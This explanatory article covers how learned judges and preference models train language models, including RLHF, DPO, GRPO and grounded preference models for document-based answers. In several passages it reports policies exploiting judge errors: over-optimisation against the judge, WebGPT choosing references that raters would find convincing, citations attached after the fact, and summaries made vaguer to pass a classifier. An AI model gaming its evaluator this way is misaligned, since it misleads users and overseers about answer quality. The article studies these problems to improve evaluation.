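# Grounded preference models and the reliance of language-model alignment on learned judges

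## How a learned judge trains a language model

A grounded preference model is a neural network that reads a document, a conversation about it and a candidate answer, then scores the answer. Developers use the score to train the language model that wrote the answer, so that its answers stick more closely to the document. A grounded preference model is one kind of learned judge, which is any trained model whose judgments of answers are used in training or evaluation. Much of the training meant to make conversational AI systems behave as people intend, an aim researchers call alignment, relies on learned judges because one training run can produce more answers than people could read. Learned judges make mistakes, and the model being trained can learn them. How much this matters depends on what the judge does and at which points it is used.

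A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained. After its first training, on internet text, a model only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model of the same size with further training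 answered in two sentences and stopped.

That further training took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, built on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked models' answers, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and was trained to write answers that the second model scored higher. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

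### From comparisons to scores

A preference model, which papers usually call a reward model, is a learned judge trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of them labelled "better", and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A single ranking can also supply many pairs. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. To build a preference model, developers typically replace the last layer of a language model, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number.

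The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to the pairs. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths with some noise. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the first answer wins is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

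Suppose the two scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the first answer has an 82% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82%, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore means very little on its own, and two false answers can be 1.5 points apart as easily as two true ones.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

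$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the labeller chose the answer that scores 2.0, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the parameters is larger. The formula uses the labeller's choice but not the reasons for it. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a preference model that perfectly reproduced one contractor's choices would still differ from another contractor's on roughly a quarter of pairs.

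### The objective: score minus penalty

Once the preference model exists, training the policy $\pi$ means looking for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy gives each token in a 100-token answer 1.22 times the probability that the starting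 model did, the logarithms of these ratios add up to about 20. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 1, so a score of 2.0 is reduced to about 1.0.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The first reason implies that the judge's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. This leads to over-optimisation, where further training raises the judge's score but no longer improves true quality.

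The objective also has an exact solution, which shows how much protection the penalty gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of the answer's score divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, if an answer scores 1.5 points above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's grows by a factor of 4.5. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. Real training runs may stop far short of this optimum, but a small $\beta$ gives little protection against a wrong score if optimisation goes on long enough.

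Developers set $\beta$ by experiment. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 by default and 0.0325 for larger preference models, on the view that better judges are harder to over-optimise. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used 0.001 and 0.003 with a reward that was always 0 or 1. These values are not directly comparable because judges score on different scales. Some work on mathematical reasoning, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. This work uses a fixed rule instead of a learned judge to check answers against known solutions. A plausible reason for omitting the penalty is that such a rule does not become less accurate when the policy's way of writing changes.

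### Four ways to act on the scores

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. When PPO is applied to language, the policy writes answers and the preference model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Another network, the value function, learns to predict the score, and the difference between the actual score and the prediction is called the advantage. PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It caps the gain from moving this ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. On seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82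 with this cap and −0.39 without it. The cap discourages large changes from the policy just before each update, whereas the KL penalty discourages moving far from the starting policy. InstructGPT's training used both PPO and a KL penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the method first appeared, the policy writes a group of answers to one question, the judge scores each, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

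$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four answers with scores of 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the advantages, because they depend only on how each score compares with the others in its group. If all four scores were equal, they would not push the policy in any direction. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and about 144,000 questions, so the judge must score more than nine million answers in a full pass. The 7-billion-parameter policy's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

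Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate preference model during training. It turns the exact solution above around: an answer's score equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses differences between scores, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

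Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with the strongest effect when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. A learned judge, if one is used, labels the pairs before this step. For a DPO baseline, Chen and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt, automatically checked the share of correct claims in each, and paired the two answers whose shares differed most, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. The labels usually exist before training begins, though Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that a judge can also label new pairs as the policy changes.

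Best-of-n selection uses the preference model without changing the policy's parameters. The policy writes n answers, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The GPT-3 system in *WebGPT* (2021), which searched the web and answered with references, used n of 4, 16 or 64. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from PPO training against the same preference model. Best-of-n requires more computation for every question. It also moves the output away from the starting model. A common formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, puts the KL divergence at about 3.2 for n = 64, but in examples from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the exact divergence levels off as n grows, while the formula keeps rising. To keep the benefit without the repeated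 sampling, developers can fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, a method Lambert discusses as rejection sampling.

### Judges that output numbers and judges that write

The preference models described so far are scalar judges, which take in text and output one number. A generative judge is a language model that reads instructions, a question and one or more answers, and writes its verdict in words. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between numerical and natural-language outputs. Using a generative judge is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

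A generative judge can start without preference pairs because its criterion is written in a prompt, which a developer can rewrite. Training still needs a number, so a program has to extract one from the judge's text. Chen and colleagues tried two versions. One judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The other checked an answer for contradictions with a set of documents, and the reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise. A learned judge that returns accept or reject, like the second one, is a verifier. Coarse verdicts are a drawback under GRPO because a group of answers that all pass or all fail contributes no advantage.

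The two kinds often work in sequence, with a generative judge labelling pairs of answers and a scalar judge learning from the labels. The scalar judge therefore also learns the generative judge's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trace the use of language models as labellers to Constitutional AI, in which a model compared answers for harmlessness using principles that people had written.

### Documents, and what follows from them

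A policy that answers from memory can be outdated or wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step before the policy answers. A retriever finds passages relevant to the question, and the system places them in the prompt. The retriever can be as simple as BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Even with the passage in the prompt, the policy may not follow it. *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues at IBM, 2024) starts from this problem and proposes a scalar judge that takes the document as input along with the conversation and the answer.

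Such a judge needs a criterion for what a document supports, usually textual entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is. "The museum closes at four on Sundays" entails "The museum does not stay open until six on Sundays" and contradicts "The museum closes at six every day". It does neither to "Admission is free on Sundays", and datasets usually label such pairs neutral. Entailment does not depend on whether the premise is true, so an outdated leaflet still entails an outdated closing time. A check for contradictions is weaker than a check for entailment because it accepts neutral sentences, such as the one about free admission.

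### One question through the whole pipeline

Suppose the museum wants an assistant for its website. A visitor asks when the museum closes on Sundays, and the retriever returns a passage that gives six o'clock for Monday to Saturday and four o'clock for Sunday. At this stage the policy sometimes writes "four" and sometimes "six".

The developer has no budget for human labellers, so they use a large language model to compare the two answers. It marks "four" as the better one. This is the first time a judge's judgement enters the training process, and the preference model does not exist yet. If the labelling model had missed the last words of the passage, the pair would have entered the dataset with "six" marked as better, and training would have pushed the preference model towards "six".

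After training on many thousands of pairs, the preference model gives "four" a score of 2.0 and "six" a score of 0.5. GRPO then trains the language model using groups of four answers. In one group, two answers are "four", with an advantage of +1, and two are "six", with an advantage of −1, so the update makes "four" more likely and "six" less likely. The preference model scores every answer to every question, and no person compares the answers with the passage. If it had given "four, and admission is free" an even higher score, the same arithmetic would have made the invented claim about admission more likely.

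The training run produces several saved versions of the policy, and the developer chooses which to keep. Developers often use a judge for this choice too. OpenAI, for example, picked the imitation-trained version of InstructGPT by its preference-model score on held-out prompts. If the finished assistant uses best-of-n, it generates several drafts and shows the visitor the one the preference model scores highest.

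The last step is to test whether the new assistant is better than the old one. The InstructGPT team used human ratings as its main measure. Naseem and colleagues had GPT-4 make the comparison, and a museum that does the same will report a learned judge's opinion as its result.

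## What it means for an answer to be grounded

In the museum example, the preference model scored "four" above "six", and the passage on opening hours supported "four". People call such an answer grounded, but the word covers at least five properties, and an answer can have some without the others.

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied document, whether or not the document is right, and factually accurate if it is true. Citation support means that the cited passage backs up the answer. An answer can agree with the document as a whole and still cite an irrelevant paragraph. An answer should also address the question. "The museum does not stay open all night" is faithful and accurate, but it doesn't help a visitor planning a Sunday afternoon. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient, as a model should if the visitor asks about parking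 and the passage gives only the hours.

Researchers don't always use separate words for agreement with a given document and agreement with general knowledge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" for both, although its benchmark tests only the former. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide whenever the document is correct and complete. Suppose the museum's passage is a year old, and the museum has since moved its Saturday closing time from six to five. Suppose also that admission is free on Sundays and there is no café, but the passage mentions neither fact.

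| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passage | "The museum closes at four on Sundays." | "The museum closes at six on Saturdays." |
| Not supported by the passage | "Admission is free on Sundays." | "There is a café on the roof." |

A judge that is given only the passage can tell whether the passage supports an answer. To tell whether the answer is true, it would have to use knowledge from its own training, which may be as out of date as the passage. Training against such a judge therefore pushes a policy towards supported answers, and how many of those are true depends on how accurate the documents are.

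### Support and the absence of contradiction

To train or test a judge, developers need a definition of support that different readers will apply in the same way. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a source supports a claim if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]."

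A claim has to make sense by itself before an annotator can test it against a source. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports the expanded claim even though it doesn't state his age, because the listener can subtract one date from the other. How much a listener may add is a matter of judgement. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the listener knows that these films make up the trilogy. The test doesn't cover whether the source is right, because Rashkin and colleagues treat the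 quality of the source as something to measure separately.

Some training rewards use a weaker test, which checks only for contradictions and so accepts both the invented café and the true sentence about free admission. A policy trained only to avoid contradictions can invent claims about any subject the documents don't cover. The weaker test also always accepts "I don't know", even when the answer is in the document. The support test rejects the café, but it also rejects the true sentence about admission.

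An answer can also pass the support test and fail the contradiction test if the two are applied to different text. Suppose the retriever returns the museum's usual opening hours and a notice that it will close at two this Sunday. The usual hours support the answer "four", and the notice contradicts it. The same thing happens when a judge is given a short quotation that the source retracts in the next paragraph.

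### When the document is wrong, divided or silent

FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, tests how models handle flawed documents. Some contain plainly false statements, such as that wood is magnetic, and a model passes by following the document, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes. The chat models in the 2024 tests often answered from common knowledge instead, according to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025). This scoring is right for a test of faithfulness, but it would be a strange way to reward a general assistant, whose users mostly want to know what is true. An answer can be both faithful and true if it names its source. For example, "According to this leaflet, wood is magnetic" is true because the leaflet contains that claim.

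FaithEval also includes documents that contradict each other. In an example in *Thomson* (2026), two documents give different names for the same character, and the model has to report the conflict instead of choosing one. Requiring only that the documents entail the answer doesn't lead to this reply. Each document entails its own answer, and the two together entail every answer, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every sentence. A developer who wants the policy to report disagreements has to require that separately.

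The most common difficulty is probably a document that is relevant but lacks the answer. *Thomson* describes a FaithEval item whose text gives a 2009 figure for solo drivers but only a 2015 figure for carpoolers, then asks which group was larger in 2009. The correct reply is "unknown", but a model might know the missing figure from its training and name the group that was in fact larger. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, call this internal knowledge leakage and treat it as an error, because they evaluate models on answering strictly from the context. The argument for this rule is that a reader who has only the document cannot tell a remembered fact from an invented one, though the rule seems harsh when the answer is true.

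Their benchmark pairs each question with two contexts, one that contains the answer and one whose key information they changed so that it no longer does. A faithful model answers in the first case and abstains in the second. They tested 39 models with up to 70 billion parameters from openly released families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and most answered too readily. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the questions whose context was insufficient and abstained on 6% of those whose context was sufficient. With reasoning on, it answered 57% of the former and abstained on 2% of the latter. A few models abstained too readily. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 48% of the questions it had the evidence to answer. The best model chose correctly with both contexts for about 75% of questions.

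Training shifts this balance but doesn't easily remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that training on more examples of answering made over-answering worse, while training on more examples of declining made models decline too often. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the context was sufficient.

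### A temperature and a whale

Two examples from Naseem and colleagues show how the choice of judge affects these properties. They trained the same language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, against their grounded preference model and against two other judges, OA-RM and WeCheck. OA-RM, a preference model from the OpenAssistant project, had learned from preferences for helpful answers, without documents. WeCheck is a classifier that measures whether one text is faithful to another.

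In the first example, the document describes boats and navigation on the River Welland in England. The user asks where the river starts and finishes, then asks for the water temperature at its mouth. The policy trained with OA-RM answered "15 degrees Celsius". This addresses the question directly and sounds reasonable, but the document neither supports nor contradicts it, so a check for contradictions would have accepted it. The policy trained with the grounded preference model replied that the document does not provide the temperature.

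That reply is correct, but it is awkward for an entailment test because no sentence in the document states that the temperature is missing. A judge can confirm an ordinary claim from a single sentence, but to confirm this reply it has to read the whole document and check that the temperature appears nowhere in it. A judge that looks for a supporting sentence and finds none might reject the abstention.

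The second example shows the opposite fault. The user asked where the sperm whale gets its name. The policy trained with WeCheck replied that the sperm whale is the largest toothed whale and gave the sizes of adult males and newborns. Naseem and colleagues report that WeCheck favoured answers that overlap heavily with the document, even if they didn't answer the question. The policy trained with the grounded preference model explained that the name comes from spermaceti, a waxy substance once used in soap and candles. Naseem and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either fault occurs. They also admit that their own judge sometimes gives too much weight to faithfulness and too little to whether the response answers the question.

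A reply can be fully supported by its source document and still fail to answer the question. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". A financial report would support this reply, but the user still hasn't learned the reasons. Since short and vague replies are the easiest to support, their benchmark first disqualifies any reply that does not address the request, then checks whether the document supports the remaining replies. Learned judges make both decisions. The benchmark's second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), kept the prompts but updated the judge models, so the same answer could pass in one version and fail in the other.

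### When people judged the evidence

Three systems from 2021 and 2022 show what developers asked human raters to judge before learned judges took over this work. The developers of the first, OpenAI's *WebGPT*, wanted accurate answers but found it too difficult and subjective to ask raters to research every claim. They asked instead whether each claim was supported, meaning that either a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it. Raters compared two answers at a time. They rated the trustworthiness of the references, marked the claims in each answer for support and relevance, and then gave an overall preference. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Only the overall preference went into training, so the preference model had to learn from about 16,000 of these preferences how much support mattered.

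Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit. OpenAI also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited a web page in support. OpenAI warned that the training encouraged models to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if other evidence contradicted them.

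*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that made the evidence easier to check. The system sends a question to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to a 280-billion-parameter language model. The model writes a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. A constraint on the model's output ensures that the quotation appears word for word in the page. Raters therefore didn't have to check for invented quotations and could concentrate on whether the quotation supported the claim.

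Raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Under the instructions, an answer they knew to be false did not count as supported. Raters then said which of two responses they preferred. A preference model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 33,242 rated pairs to predict these preferences and whether a response was both supported and plausible. Both the raters and the model were given the quotation without the rest of the page, so neither could detect whether the next paragraph contradicted it.

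Menick and colleagues used the preference model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection. On 115 short factual questions, raters found the best system's answers both supported and plausible 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for reference answers written by people, a difference within the margin of error. On 121 questions that called for longer explanations, the best system reached 67%. Much of this performance came from selection. On the short questions, the same model scored only 50% with a single answer, compared with 80% when the preference model chose the best of 64.

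The preference model also decided when to abstain. If the best answer's score fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". With the threshold set so that the system attempted 70% of questions, the share of attempted answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to above 90% on the short questions, and from 67% to above 80% on the longer ones. One threshold worked for every question, which is slightly surprising because training on pairs only fixes the differences between scores for the same prompt. The extra task may have helped, because it made the model assess each answer separately. Abstaining on a low score is also cruder than recognising that a document doesn't contain the answer, because a low score can mean that the evidence is missing, that the answer is off-topic, or that the quotation is badly chosen.

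Menick and colleagues had raters judge GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions in two ways. With the quotations in view, raters found 59% of the answers supported and plausible. Without the quotations, but with the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22% truthful and informative. The original language model, answering without documents, had been truthful 31% of the time, so GopherCite was less truthful by this measure. This may be partly because TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful, and GopherCite gave an informative answer 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model.

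In one failure, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. In another, it was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, despite the instruction about answers they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they realized the claims weren't true.

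On a strict reading, these quotations don't support the answers at all. The page about *Fahrenheit 451* describes a fireman in a novel who burns houses, but the user hadn't asked about a novel. Clearer instructions or a better judge could catch this kind of mistake. An outdated or false source is harder to deal with, because the quotation does support the answer. Menick and colleagues also point out that the format itself makes some true claims hard to support. Few people write that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so the system has nothing to quote for the true answer, though it can quote a famous slogan for the false one. Similarly, to support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", the system would need a list of every president's occupations.

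Six months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to conversation with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind system. Sparrow chose between answering from memory and searching first, and raters saw any evidence it had used. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time. This result combined reinforcement learning with best-of-eight selection. The original model, with a prompt and the same kind of selection, reached 71%.

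Glaese and colleagues state that supported answers are not necessarily correct, and they checked correctness separately. Some of the researchers read 100 conversations with Sparrow and fact-checked each reply against outside sources before rating its evidence. They judged about 80% of the replies true or mostly true. This is close to the 78% for support, but the two figures come from different conversations, raters and questions, so we can infer little from the match about whether the supported answers were the true ones. The raters in the correctness check had asked ordinary questions, and Glaese and colleagues note that anyone trying to find false answers could easily do so.

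None of these human judgements showed whether a system had used the evidence it cited. GopherCite wrote its claim first and its quotation second, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from its training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree. In their experiment, the model had not relied on the cited document in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about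 as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often.

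## A preference model built from entailment data and synthetic pairs

Raters took about ten minutes over each WebGPT comparison, and a preference model needs thousands of comparisons. In 2023 two groups looked for a signal that required less human time. A team at Google and Bar-Ilan University used an existing entailment classifier as the judge, and a team at Microsoft used software to build preference pairs from written principles. IBM's grounded preference model, published the following year, combines elements of both approaches.

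### Borrowed entailment and stated principles

A summary should follow from the article it summarises, so a classifier that recognises entailment can grade summaries without human examples of good ones. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) used such a classifier to provide the reward. The policy was an 11-billion-parameter model already trained to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. A classifier of the same size took the article as premise and each finished summary as hypothesis. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to entailment, so a probability of 99% gave about −0.01 and a probability of 1% gave −4.6. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original summariser.

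Training raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 64% to 95%. Human raters then read the summaries of 100 articles and marked whether each article supported its summary, with instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation. They found that the share of supported summaries rose from 27% to 57%. Ratings for salience, or how well a summary picked out the important content, also rose from 62% to 78%. The classifier was a successful judge here even though nobody had trained it for summarisation.

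The errors that remained after policy training make it harder to attribute the gap between the classifier and the raters to the raters' strictness. After training, the classifier accepted 95% of summaries and the raters judged 57% to be supported, so at least 38% were accepted without being supported. Since 43% were unsupported, the classifier's false-positive rate was at least 88%. The same calculation for the policy before training gives at least 50%. These bounds are rough because the classifier's figures come from the whole test set and the raters' from 100 articles. Still, the classifier itself had not changed, and training had removed many of the errors it could detect while leaving those it couldn't.

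Most of the remaining errors were small additions. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues note that he did hold such a post. The classifier accepted most additions of this kind, perhaps because the same facts had appeared in its own training data.

The policy also began writing safer summaries during training. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed, mostly from rejection to acceptance. The policy had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest, in 27 of them and had replaced a detail with something broader in 13. These edits are sensible in moderation, but the summaries from a policy with only 220 million parameters shrank to half the length of the human-written references.

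Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a new preference model in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They started with 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where readers vote on answers, and added pairs of answers built from principles they call axioms. An answer to the question asked should beat an answer to a related question, and an answer written with search results should beat one written without them. An answer should also beat a version of itself in which a language model has replaced facts with believable falsehoods.

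Human annotators compared language models' answers to difficult research questions. A preference model trained only on readers' votes agreed with the annotators 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the pairs from all the axioms raised agreement to 66.8% for a model of the same size, about 220 million parameters. GPT-4 agreed slightly less often, at 65.4%. Rosset and colleagues did not use their model to train a policy.

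Rosset and colleagues checked the axioms against human judgements. Annotators preferred the answer written with search results only 57% of the time, apparently because ChatGPT could already answer well enough without searching. GPT-4, used as the annotator, preferred it 71% of the time. When comparing a highly voted human answer with a corrupted one, annotators chose the human answer in 61% of cases and GPT-4 did so in 87%. Rosset and colleagues removed any type of pair on which human agreement fell below 70%. A principle that sounds self-evident can still produce labels not much better than chance, and they could only find this out by collecting some human judgements.

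### Four substitutes for a human preference

Naseem and colleagues set out to build preference data for grounded answers without human preference labels or a proprietary model such as GPT-4. Each example in their data combines a document, a conversation that ends with a user's question, and a response. They train the judge on pairs of these examples with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Ordinary preference pairs differ only in the response, but these pairs may instead share a response and differ in the document or the question, which affects what a judge can learn.

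**Re-paired entailment labels.** Most of the data came from people who had labelled entailment for other purposes. If two labelled examples share a premise or a hypothesis, and only one is an entailment, the recipe makes them a pair and the entailment wins. Naseem and colleagues applied this to six datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs |
|---|---|
| SciTail | 708,581 |
| FEVER | 522,181 |
| VitaminC | 318,302 |
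| MNLI | 274,720 |
| SNLI | 51,485 |
| HoVer | 9,072 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia. *TRUE* (2022) reproduces an example in which the evidence is that Ron Weasley is a character in the Harry Potter series and the claim is that he is a President. That claim would lose to the claim that he is a fictional character, which shares the same premise. VitaminC suits pairs that share a hypothesis, because its annotators started from Wikipedia sentences before and after a revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. If the museum's old leaflet gives a Saturday closing time of six o'clock and a new one gives five, "The museum closes at five on Saturdays" wins with the new leaflet and loses with the old. Because the response is identical in both examples, a judge cannot separate them by style and has to use the document.

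The recipe assumes that a statement that follows from the document is a better answer than one that does not. It cannot account for whether the statement answers the user's question, because entailment datasets pair statements with evidence and include no questions. If a visitor asks about Sunday, the entailment label favours "The museum opens on Mondays" over "It closes at four, and admission is free" because only the first follows from the passage, even though it is useless to the visitor. The recipe also never pairs a contradiction with a neutral statement, since neither is an entailment, so it cannot teach the judge whether misreporting the opening hours (a contradiction) is worse than inventing a café (a neutral statement).

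Some datasets contain several questions about one document, each with its own response. Naseem and colleagues kept the document and a response but swapped in another question about the same document. In the museum example, "It closes at four on Sundays" is preferred when the question is about Sunday closing and rejected when it is about ticket prices. The response is faithful to the document in both cases, so the label depends only on whether it fits the question, which the entailment pairs don't test.

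The assumption that a response to one question does not answer another fails when questions overlap. "Six on Saturdays and four on Sundays" is a good reply to a question about weekend hours and to one about Sunday alone, but the recipe would label it bad if it were swapped from one to the other. Rosset and colleagues had faced a similar problem and excluded related questions that were close enough to be paraphrases. Even so, their annotators preferred a question's most popular human answer to an answer borrowed from a related question only 74% of the time. Naseem and colleagues describe no such filter, and questions about a single page may well overlap more than questions from across a website.

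To build their "model-gap" pairs, Naseem and colleagues ranked five openly available language models from strongest to weakest: Falcon-180B, Falcon-40B, and three sizes of Flan-T5. For each pair, two of these models answered the same question about the same document, and the researchers labeled the higher-ranked model's answer as preferred, regardless of its content. The questions came from five datasets of document-based questions and conversations.

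A better model may give better answers on average, but this recipe assumes that it does so every time. When Rosset and colleagues compared answers to their research questions, annotators preferred GPT-4's to ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs, but ChatGPT's to those of the smaller Vicuna-13B in only 69%. Those questions called for long analysis, where a larger model's extra ability can improve the answer. On a short factual question about a passage, the larger model may do worse. If the passage says nothing about parking, Falcon-180B might invent a courteous paragraph about a car park behind the building while Flan-T5 replies "not stated", and the recipe would teach the judge to prefer Falcon-180B's answer.

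The judge may also be able to label these pairs correctly without using the document. The two responses in each pair answer the same question about the same document, but different models wrote them. If the stronger model tends to write longer or more fluent text, the judge can get most labels right from style alone. Naseem and colleagues do not test for this, so it is unknown how much the judge relied on style.

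**Sampled answers that fail a faithfulness check.** The last recipe starts with a faithful response from an existing dataset and generates unfaithful ones to pair with it. Two Flan-T5 models answered the same question at a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more likely and so encourages mistakes. Three automatic faithfulness metrics then scored the answers, and those that scored below a threshold became the rejected responses. ANLI, named after the dataset used to train it, classifies entailment. FactCC was trained on summaries altered by simple rules, and SummaC combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences. Naseem and colleagues call this recipe "distill" because it transfers knowledge from the metrics to the preference model.

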